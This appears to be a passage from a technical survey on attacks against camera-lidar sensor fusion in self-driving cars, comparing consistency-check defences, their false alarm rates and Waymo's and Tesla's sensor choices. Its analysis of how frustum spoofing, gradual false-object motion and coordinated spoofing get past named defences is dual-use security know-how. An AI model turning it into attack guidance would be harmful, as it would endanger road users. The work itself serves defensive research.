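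*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for robots and vehicles, describes a method by El-Fatyany that cleans each sensor's data before fusion so that a patch in one input does not corrupt the combined features. It does not mention any test of the method against an attacker who knows how the cleaning works. JPEG compression, a simple method of the same type, failed against Tu and colleagues' object, which they had not designed to survive it. The survey also presents adversarial training on both sensors as a remedy for the harm that training on one sensor does to the other, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments it helped only slightly.

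*Agent-OBJ* (2026) calls for defences against objects that mislead camera and lidar together. Single-source training does not address such objects, because it assumes that the other inputs are intact. If an object corrupted two of three inputs consistently, an odd-one-out network could exclude the intact input because it disagrees with the other two.

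## Checking whether the sensors agree as a way to detect attacks

A consistency check runs alongside the fusion network, compares the outputs of different sensors, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Unlike robust training, which changes how the network responds to corrupted data, it leaves the network unchanged. It suits a car with only cameras and lidar, because two sources are enough to detect that one is wrong, though not to tell which.

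### From a prediction to an alarm

The software uses the data from sensor A to predict what sensor B should report, then measures how far the prediction is from the actual data:

m = distance( g(A), B ), with an alarm if m > θ

Here g is the prediction, m is the mismatch, and θ is the threshold, which engineers choose from recordings of normal driving. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of unattacked frames that do. Lowering θ raises both, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

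The simplest check matches lidar boxes with camera boxes, as late fusion does. A car with deep fusion may need extra detectors to produce these boxes. Other checks compare depth at individual pixels, compare learned features, or test whether objects move plausibly from one frame to the next.

Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, combined several comparisons in LIFE, a system for cars with stereo cameras and lidar. LIFE matches camera and lidar detections in the front view and checks whether lidar points confirm distinctive points in the camera data. It also uses a learned model to predict sensor readings and compares the predictions with the real readings. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) notes that the tests covered only basic spoofing.

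### Comparing two measurements of depth

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared lidar depth with depth from a pair of cameras. A nearby object appears at different columns in the two images, and the difference d, called the disparity, gives its depth:

z = f · b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and b the distance between the cameras. A neural network finds the matching pixels and produces a disparity map. The software then converts each lidar distance into a disparity and compares the two. A pixel counts as inconsistent if the disparities differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the smaller one. The mismatch m is the share of inconsistent pixels among all those with a lidar reading.

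The tests used 1,000 sets of readings from KITTI. The simulated lidar attack added a false block 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, 6 to 10 metres ahead. The camera attack added a bright spot with a radius of at least 187 pixels to an image only 375 pixels high. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that compares depth maps from three cameras. The average detection rates were:

| Check | Chosen false alarm rate | Lidar and two cameras | Three cameras |
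|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0% | 99.46% | 99.94% |
| Depth | 1% | 99.89% | 99.97% |
| Depth | 5% | 99.91% | 100% |
| Boxes, IoU of 0.5 | not reported | 65.32% | 67.17% |
| Boxes, IoU of 0.7 | not reported | 59.54% | 63.39% |

Comparing depth has a clear advantage over comparing boxes when a bright spot covers empty road, because no box changes. But the results for boxes are hard to interpret. Requiring a closer match between boxes should produce more mismatches and so more alarms, yet the detection rate fell.

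The depth check was much weaker against camera attacks that covered little of the image. It detected over 90% of spots that covered 24% of the image, but few of those that covered 5% to 15%. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the smaller spots hardly affected the object detector they tested. That reasoning works for glare, but an adversarial patch can hide a car while covering only a small part of the image. A printed patch is also a physical surface, so stereo cameras and lidar should measure the same depth for it.

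The frustum attack, which places false lidar points in line with a real car, should be easier to detect this way because stereo cameras measure distance. Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are half a metre apart. A car at 10 metres has a disparity of 50 pixels, while false points at 20 metres correspond to 25 pixels, a clear mismatch. The check no longer works at long range, where a real car at 40 metres and false points at 50 metres correspond to disparities of 12.5 and 10 pixels, a difference below the 3-pixel limit.

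Even a clear mismatch may not raise an alarm, because the check adds up mismatches across the whole image. If the camera's view contains 20,000 lidar points, 200 false ones are only 1% of the total. In normal driving, up to about 20% of the pixels were inconsistent. Counting mismatches separately for each detected object would make a small attack easier to detect, but the method as tested does not do this.

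### Working out which sensor is wrong

With more sensors, the pattern of alarms can identify the attacked one. Zhang and colleagues used one lidar and three cameras. Camera 3 supplies the reference image, and combining it with each of the other sensors gives three depth maps. Comparing them in pairs produces these patterns:

| Depth maps compared | Lidar attacked | Camera 1 attacked | Camera 2 attacked | Camera 3 attacked |
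|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and camera 1 | alarm | alarm | none | alarm |
| Lidar and camera 2 | alarm | none | alarm | alarm |
| Camera 1 and camera 2 | none | alarm | alarm | alarm |

With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the method identified the attacked sensor 98.15% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues also prove that it works with one lidar and n cameras if the attacker controls at most n − 2 sensors. With five cameras, the attacker could control three of the six sensors, although according to control theory no system can correct for half its sensors being corrupted. The proof avoids this limit by assuming that any comparison involving an attacked sensor always raises an alarm. That assumption fails if an attacker makes several sensors report the same false depth.

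### Comparing features over time

*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* describes AION, a newer detector for attacks that delay one sensor's data. AION learns camera and lidar features that change smoothly over time, then uses dynamic time warping to find the best way to line up the two sequences. If the lidar data are three frames late, current camera features match lidar features from the wrong place in the sequence, and the misalignment score rises.

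The paper reports results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On KITTI and nuScenes, AION averaged 0.9493 for camera attacks, 0.9495 for lidar attacks, and 0.9195 for most attacks on both sensors.

These AUROCs are good, but they do not determine how well a detector works at a very low false alarm rate. If the scores for normal and attacked data followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch half the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and only 22% at a 0.1% rate. AION's real scores may have a different distribution.

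Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as one of the gaps in the research. This overstates the gap, since two such defences, LIFE and the depth check, date from 2021. But each addresses only some of the ways an attacker can deceive a fusion system.

### Checks that do not compare sensors

Some defences test whether lidar data are physically plausible, without using the camera. CARLO uses the fact that a solid car blocks laser pulses. If many pulses appear to have passed through a detected car and hit something behind it, CARLO rejects the car as false. ShadowCatcher examines the region behind an object, where a real object leaves a "shadow" with few points. SVF, which also doesn't use the camera, changes the detector by adding to each lidar point a confidence score computed from a front view of the lidar data.

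PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement matches the detector's label. If a patch makes the detector label a car as a person, the object's track still shows the size and speed of a car. *That Person Moves Like A Car* reports that PercepGuard detected 99% of adaptive attacks, with 5% false alarms, when it also used information such as the vehicle's own speed. In physical tests with displayed and projected patches, it detected 96% of attacks. But the method needs a track, so it does not address objects that the detector never reports.

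### The frustum attack against existing defences

Hallyburton and colleagues tested CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher against nearly 25,000 frustum attacks each. They used 10 to 200 false points, placed 5 to 16 metres behind a real car. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded with the defence running, and the share of real objects that ShadowCatcher wrongly rejected:

| Detector | Attacks that passed CARLO | Attacks that passed ShadowCatcher | Real objects rejected by ShadowCatcher |
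|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum PointNets | 99.76% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

CARLO detects false cars by checking whether lidar pulses travel through them. It fails here because the real car blocks most of the pulses that would otherwise travel through the false car. SVF, tested with PointPillars, let 90.3% of attacks through because the false points are consistent with the front view.

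ShadowCatcher rejected a larger share of real objects than of false ones with every detector in the table. However, Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild all three defences because no source code was available, and their version of ShadowCatcher performed worse than the original. They attribute this partly to the original designers tuning it on the test data and using the true object positions, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have.

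CARLO also created a new weakness. An attacker could place false points behind a real car to make it seem that pulses had passed through the car, so that CARLO discarded the detection. The attack used up to 200 randomly scattered points and removed objects 50 metres away more than 40% of the time.

These experiments provide little evidence about checks between camera and lidar, because the three defences use lidar alone. Hallyburton and colleagues did not run LIFE, but they argue that each of its parts would miss the attack. The false points project onto a real car in the image, so the detections match. The camera supplies few distinctive points to compare with lidar, and the false points lie where LIFE makes no comparison. The learned model also works with the front view, in which the attack looks normal. They also cite Liu and Park's own report that LIFE cannot detect a false object when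 most of the injected points lie behind or very near real objects.

Checking motion did not stop the attack either. The tracker in their experiments accepted a new position only if it was close enough to the predicted one, using

zᵀ Q⁻¹ z

where z is the difference between the measured and predicted positions and Q describes its expected spread. The limit was set to accept 99% of genuine measurements. For a single coordinate, that allows a deviation of about 2.6 standard deviations. An attacker can stay within the limit by moving the false car a little at a time, as in the simulated encounter at a junction.

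### How many false alarms a driver would get

A check that runs on ten frames a second runs 36,000 times an hour. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, it would produce 36 false alarms an hour. Zhang and colleagues identified attacked sensors best at a rate of 1%, which would produce 360 false alarms an hour from a single comparison.

The "0%" threshold can still produce false alarms, because it is only the highest mismatch in a sample of normal driving. If that sample included all 1,000 sets of readings, a new frame from the same conditions would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the highest value, which is again about 36 false alarms an hour.

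Attacks are presumably very rare, so almost all alarms would be false even if the check detected every attack. Suppose a car encounters one two-second attack in 10,000 hours. The check flags all 20 attacked frames, but it also flags 360,000 normal ones, so only about one flagged frame in 18,000 comes from an attack. Raising that fraction much would require a lower false alarm rate, not better detection.

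One way to lower it is to require several flagged frames in a row. How well this works depends on whether false alarms are independent. The third column below assumes that each flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, as might happen while a car drives past a glass building:

| Flagged frames required | False alarms, if independent | False alarms, if they persist | Distance travelled while waiting, at 50 km/h |
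|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | 3.6 an hour | 0 m |
| 2 | one in 28 hours | 3.2 an hour | 1.4 m |
| 3 | one in 28,000 hours | 2.9 an hour | 2.8 m |
| 10 | practically none | 1.4 an hour | 12.5 m |

Raising an alarm only after the sensors disagree for three frames in a row nearly eliminates independent false alarms but barely reduces persistent ones. It can also make attacks harder to detect. If the check flags each attacked frame with an independent probability of 90%, it flags three given frames in a row only 73% of the time. Requiring disagreement in any three of five frames raises this to 99%, with a slightly longer delay.

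### Why sensors disagree without an attack

False alarms are likely to persist because many of their causes last for more than a frame:

- **Glass.** Laser pulses can pass through a window or bounce off it, so lidar may record a point behind the glass or in the wrong place.
- **Rain and spray.** Drops can return laser pulses from places where the camera image shows clear road.
- **Obstructed views.** A lidar on the roof can detect a pedestrian behind a parked car that blocks the view of a lower camera.
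- **Range.** The nuScenes lidar has a stated range of 70 metres, so more distant cars may appear in the image without any lidar points.
- **Vibration.** Bumps shift a camera slightly relative to the lidar. According to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, recalibrating while driving cannot prevent this.

Timing differences add further errors. Shahriar and colleagues give typical rates of 30 to 60 frames a second for cameras and 10 to 20 for lidar, so the software often has to pair data from slightly different moments. *AsyncBEV*, by Wang, Caesar and colleagues, also lists network delays, hardware failures and overloaded processors as causes of these differences. If the lidar records a crossing car 50 milliseconds after the camera does, a car travelling at 15 metres per second will have moved 0.75 metres. At a distance of 20 metres, that is a shift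 of about 43 pixels in a nuScenes front camera.

*CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded in difficult traffic conditions, shows how much timing differences can reduce agreement between camera and lidar. Pairing the data by timestamp gave an average IoU of only 0.37, and 39% of objects reached 0.5. Matching each object's lidar points to the camera frame nearest in time raised the average to 0.46 and the share reaching 0.5 to 59%. A check that required an IoU of 0.5 would have flagged about two in five objects even with the better method.

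A threshold for sensor disagreement that varies with distance, weather and speed would reduce false alarms. *Seeing is Deceiving* proposes a monitor for conflicts between lidar and other sensors, but warns that a simple version could cause dangerous false alarms and that a better one is difficult to design. A looser threshold also makes attacks easier to hide. If the check tolerates missing lidar points in heavy rain, an attacker can wait for rain before removing the points on a car.

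### What to do after an alarm

When camera and lidar disagree about an object, deleting it can hide a real one, as in the attack on CARLO, and keeping it can cause unnecessary braking. Switching to just one of the sensors works only if the vehicle can identify which one is wrong. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining consistency checks with separate estimates of each sensor's reliability, adaptive fusion and a fallback for severe failures.

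A vehicle could also slow down while it collects more data. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 12 metres from 50 km/h and just over 4 metres from 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. Slowing down makes missing a pedestrian less dangerous, even before the vehicle has determined which sensor is right. Slowing down several times an hour would still be annoying, and sometimes dangerous in fast traffic.

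Stopping after every alarm would make the vehicle easier to disable. Hallyburton and colleagues tested four fusion networks with isolated false lidar points, and three of them mostly ignored the points. A consistency check would flag these points because no object in the image matches them. If the vehicle then made an emergency stop, an attack that fusion had defeated would succeed. The attacker wouldn't need to fake a convincing car, because any large enough disagreement between the sensors would trigger the stop.

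How the vehicle responds to a disagreement between sensors should depend on where the disagreement is and how long it lasts. A disputed object directly ahead justifies braking sooner than one beside the road. The vehicle also needs protection from attacks that the check misses. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines whether downstream controllers can keep the vehicle safe when defences in perception fail.

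### Attacks that leave the sensors in agreement

A consistency check detects differences, so it cannot detect an error that both sensors share. The following table sets out what each kind of check should find, based on how it works rather than on a test:

| Attack | Matching boxes in the image | Stereo depth against lidar | Motion over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated false lidar points | mismatch | mismatch if there are enough points | mismatch if the object appears suddenly |
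| False points behind a real car | usually agreement | mismatch if close and numerous | agreement if they move gradually |
| Patch that hides a car from the camera's detector | mismatch | agreement | mismatch if the camera had already tracked the car |
| Shaped object that both detectors miss | agreement | agreement | nothing to track |
| Matching false signals in both sensors | agreement | agreement if the depths match | agreement if they move plausibly |

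Neither detector reported the specially shaped traffic cone made by Cao and colleagues, so comparing the two detectors' object lists would not reveal the attack. The raw data still contain laser returns from a solid object. A car could brake for any group of points in its path that neither detector has matched to an object, but it would then have to distinguish obstacles from spray, exhaust and blowing leaves.

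Coordinated spoofing of the kind Khan and Hasan simulated would defeat the comparison by giving both sensors the same false object. An attacker with access to the vehicle's network can instead delay both sensors' data equally, so that the data agree but are out of date. Shahriar and colleagues point out that PercepGuard can also accept old lidar scans, because the objects in them still move plausibly. PhyScout, which checks for conflicts between sensors, can miss timestamp changes that stay within the software's tolerance for pairing data.

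Additional sources help if the attacker cannot falsify them too. Duke University's *WARNING*, a news article about the frustum attack, suggests stereo cameras and sharing data between nearby cars, since an attacker is unlikely to deceive every car at once. Shared data can also be false, so *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that checks radio messages against the car's own sensors. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who controls both can pass the check, and recommends either hardware that detects changes to a sensor's output or sensors that an attacker would have to deceive in different ways. The hardware would detect data altered inside the vehicle, but not an adversarial patch that the camera records accurately.

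*Seeing is Deceiving* tested a thermal camera as an additional sensor. When mirrors made the lidar report a vehicle that wasn't there, the thermal image showed no temperature difference between that spot and its surroundings. This check works best for vehicles with warm engines or tyres. A car parked overnight may be as cold as the road around it, so a system that rejected objects without a heat signature could miss a real car.

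## What road vehicles and reviews of the research can show

Two reviews of how researchers test attacks on vehicle perception found that few test them against fusion. Khan and colleagues classified the attacks by sensor, goal and test conditions. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, traced the attacks' effects from the sensor to the brakes.

### How often researchers test fusion

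Khan and colleagues searched for work on attacks against the perception of road vehicles and found 124 candidate papers. After removing older and less relevant ones, they had 48, published between 2019 and 2025:

| Papers that | Number out of 48 |
|---|---|
| change the data entering a sensor or the software | 41 |
| attack a system that fuses sensors | 7 |
| include real-world tests | 15 |
| propose fusion as a defence | 16 |

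Two of the seven fusion papers are about localisation, which means working out where the vehicle itself is. The other five, by Cheng, Hallyburton, Tu, Cao and Zhu and their colleagues, are about detecting objects.

The literature contains more recommendations of fusion than tests of it. Most of the 16 papers in the last row demonstrate an attack on one sensor and then recommend adding others. Khan and colleagues note that such papers often give no evidence that fusion would stop the attack.

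The review's counts are approximate. Cheng and colleagues used the nuScenes dataset and the CARLA simulator to test their printed patch, and photographed it on a real road, but the review lists KITTI as the dataset, no simulator and no real-world conditions. The figure of 15 papers with real-world tests may therefore be slightly too low.

Khan and colleagues give several practical reasons for the shortage of realistic tests. Attacking several sensors together takes expensive, synchronised equipment, and companies rarely give academics access to their fusion software. Simulators don't model in enough detail how a laser affects a camera or a lidar receiver. Road tests need a closed track, a safety driver and an instrumented car. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) met similar obstacles with lidar alone. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*,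 they printed an adversarial object and tested it on a real lidar, but left such tests out of their standard procedure because of cost, complexity and the lack of a common method.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers from 2015 to 2025, including work on drones and ground robots. Researchers had tested only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against fusion. The reviewers nevertheless conclude that fusion poses a "significant challenge" to attacks on one sensor, because a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the lidar data. This reasoning holds only if the system registers an object when either sensor detects it.

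Neither review can establish what share of fusion systems is vulnerable, because published attacks are not a random sample of attempts. Researchers choose which systems to attack, and those who fail have less to publish. The high success rates in the literature do show that particular attacks work on particular systems.

### From a wrong detection to a collision

Zhang, Luo and colleagues drew a graph for each attack, showing which errors it causes and what has to be true for each error to lead to the next. Two experts drew every graph independently and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each of six aspects. Only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty, so the method is better at identifying obstacles to an attack than at estimating its chance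 of success.

One such obstacle is duration. Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection, so an attacker who wants to hide a car usually has to hide it for many consecutive frames. If an attack works in 90% of frames and its failures are independent, it works in ten consecutive frames only 35% of the time. But the tracker's tolerance for missed detections helps mainly when it has already registered the car. If the attack hides the car from the start, the tracker may not start tracking it after only a few isolated detections.

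Distance is another obstacle, because a false object normally has to appear close to the vehicle to cause hard braking, and a nearby object returns so many lidar points that it is hard to imitate. According to the review, spoofing an object less than 5 metres away remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. An attacker might avoid this by faking a more distant car that seems to approach, as in the junction encounter that Hallyburton and colleagues simulated. The planner then brakes for a predicted collision before the false car comes close.

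The rest of the driving software can also stop an error from spreading. Researchers have attacked Baidu Apollo's neural path predictor, but Apollo uses it only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo relies mainly on the lanes. It also smooths each object's past movement and may make no prediction for a slow object. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore succeed against the predictor on its own but fail against the full Apollo system.

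Extra stages do not always help the defender, though. On nuScenes data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues combined the fusion network BEVFusion with a tracker and a path predictor, then switched a car's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's track. The new "motorcycle" track was too short for a prediction, so the system stopped forecasting the vehicle's path. The demonstration covered one scene and changed the labels directly rather than through a sensor, but it shows that an attacker may not need to hide an object to make the planner lose important information about it.

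### How close the experiments came to real driving

The main attacks on fusion differ greatly in how much of the vehicle was real:

| Attack | Sensor data | Software | Vehicle in physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: printed patch | new photographs, lidar from old recordings | research networks | still, with the camera on a tripod |
| Hallyburton and colleagues: false lidar points in line with a real car | edited recordings, plus a separate test on a real lidar | research networks, and Apollo in a simulator | attacked lidar still |
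| Shahriar and colleagues: delayed sensor data | altered recordings | research networks, including BEVFusion | none |
| Cao and colleagues: shaped object | real lidar at full size, both real sensors at reduced scale, otherwise simulated | Apollo and Autoware | full drive only in a simulator |
| Tu and colleagues: rooftop object | edited recordings | research network | none |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues: rooftop object | edited recordings | research networks | none |
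| Zhu and colleagues: objects that affect three sensors | real camera, lidar and radar | research detectors, with Apollo's planner | moving at 5 to 20 mph |
| *Agent-OBJ*: generated pedestrians | edited recordings | research networks | none |
| Khan and Hasan: matching false signals | edited recordings | research detector | none |

Only Zhu and colleagues recorded a full-size attack with every relevant sensor on a moving car. The collision in their experiment took place in a simulator, and the attacked software did not drive a real vehicle in any of these studies.

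A vehicle's response changes what its sensors record next. If one brief detection makes the car slow down, the car has more frames in which to detect the object again before reaching it. In a recording, the car continues at its original speed whatever the software detects. A simulator includes this feedback, but its images and lidar scans are less realistic.

Of the systems in the table, Apollo and Autoware are the closest to industry software, and both are open source. Khan and colleagues recommend test-track studies, or experiments that connect real vehicle hardware to simulated surroundings.

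### What Waymo and Tesla disclose

Waymo and Tesla have made opposite choices about sensors. The Tesla column covers the driver-assistance features described in *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, Tesla's page for European and Middle Eastern buyers.

| | Waymo, sixth generation | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 13 | several |
| Lidars | 4 | none used |
| Radars | 6 | none on the Cybertruck, Model 3 and Model Y |
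| Help if a camera is blocked | lidar, radar and cleaning systems | other cameras with overlapping views |
| Human supervision | no driver | attentive driver with hands on the wheel |

Waymo says its sensors have overlapping views all around the vehicle, up to 500 metres away. In 2026, it added that short-range lidars cover the same areas as the cameras, so the software can assign accurate distances to what the images show. Radar provides distance, speed and size in all lighting and weather. Mathews reported in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (2025) that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, also considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions".

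These explanations concern weather, darkness, dirt and unusual traffic. Neither of Waymo's two accounts of the sixth-generation system mentions attackers. Waymo's claim of redundancy is therefore mainly about a sensor that works badly, which is easier to handle than one that produces convincing but false data.

Tesla removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022, according to Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. In a 2021 post quoted by the Tesla news website Teslarati, chief executive Elon Musk argued that cameras are far more precise than radar, and that radar would have to improve the combined data enough to justify the added complexity. In August 2025, Futurism quoted him asking "which one wins?" if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. He said that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

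Musk's question is serious because two conflicting readings do not show which one is wrong. But removing one sensor does not correct an error in the other, and it removes the evidence that they disagree. With radar, the software could at least detect something solid ahead when the camera's detector reported an empty road.

Musk also claimed that sensor conflict prevents Waymo's cars from driving on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, and in February 2026 Waymo reported driverless miles on "an expanding network of freeways".

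A camera-only design rules out some attacks and makes others easier. An attacker can't make the vehicle brake by sending false signals to a lidar it doesn't have. But a patch that hides a car from the cameras has no lidar or radar evidence to overcome, so the vehicle depends entirely on its camera system to resist such attacks.

Overlapping cameras help when a lens is blocked. Tesla's recall notice *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* covers a fault in detecting when a camera beside the doors is blocked. In it, the company argues that its other cameras keep lane changes safe without that one. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab has one important piece that AI4 cars might need* describes a camera washer on Tesla's planned robotaxi, which addresses the same kind of problem. Neither overlapping cameras nor a washer would remove an adversarial patch from the view of the cameras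 that face it.

### Why results from research networks may not transfer

Most attacks on fusion target a network that receives images and lidar data from one moment and outputs boxes. A Waymo vehicle differs in ways that could make an attack harder:

- **More sensors.** An attacker who spoofs one lidar may also have to deceive the other lidars that cover the same area, each of which sends and receives its own pulses.
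- **More viewpoints.** Cameras in different positions record a patch or shaped object from different angles, so it has to work from all of them.
- **Maps.** Automotive Dive reports that Waymo matches detailed maps with live sensor data to locate the vehicle. A map can also expose a false or missing road sign. Zhang, Luo and colleagues accordingly list the absence of map data as a condition for attacks on signs. But a map doesn't contain the pedestrian who is crossing today.
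- **Newer lidar.** Some units vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which makes false echoes harder to insert. Researchers have found attacks on some of these units too, and Waymo's accounts do not specify whether its lidars use either method.

None of this shows how well the vehicle would resist an attack, because Waymo has not made its fusion method public. Waymo (2021) describes fusion as a way to increase confidence in its detections. Its 2026 account mentions learned models that extract as much information as possible from each sensor, but does not explain where the software combines the data or what it does when only one sensor detects an object. Those details determine whether an attacker must deceive one sensor or several.

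Secrecy makes attacks harder, since most of the strongest ones require the network's internal parameters. Khan and colleagues found that attacks made without those parameters mostly target cameras. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking the manufacturer's claims, and attackers may get around it by reverse-engineering a vehicle.

### Real incidents and safety records

The two reviews cannot show whether anyone has deliberately attacked the fused perception of a vehicle in public service, because they selected research papers, not incident reports. Khan and colleagues mention 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but do not attribute any to an attack.

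A real attack could also go unrecognised. If a printed pattern hides a pedestrian, the vehicle's records may look like those of an ordinary missed detection. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to keep the images, notice the pattern and run the same software with and without it. A false lidar object that causes a sudden stop may resemble a reflection from glass or spray, and the stop might never enter a crash database if nobody is hurt.

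Fleet mileage can give good evidence about ordinary driving. By February 2026, Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and it calls this service "safety-proven". However good the record is in ordinary traffic, it says little about attacks. To see why, let r be the rate of crashes without an attacker, a the number of attacks per mile, and q the chance that an attack causes a crash. The observed rate is then

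crashes per mile = r + a · q

If nobody attacks, a is zero and the crash record does not depend on whether attacks would succeed. Driving more miles then improves the estimate of r but gives no information about q.

Even if three attacks had been attempted in those 200 million miles and none had caused a crash, the record would not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, an attack that succeeds more than half the time. Three attempts that each had a 63% chance of success would all fail about 5% of the time. The actual number of attempts is unknown, so the mileage doesn't support even this weak limit.

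The mileage also comes from older vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo was only about to begin driverless operation with its sixth-generation system, which has fewer than half as many cameras as the previous one and redesigned lidar and radar. Resistance to a patch or a false echo depends on the particular sensors and software, so it would need a separate test on the new vehicle, even if the accident rate proves as good or better.
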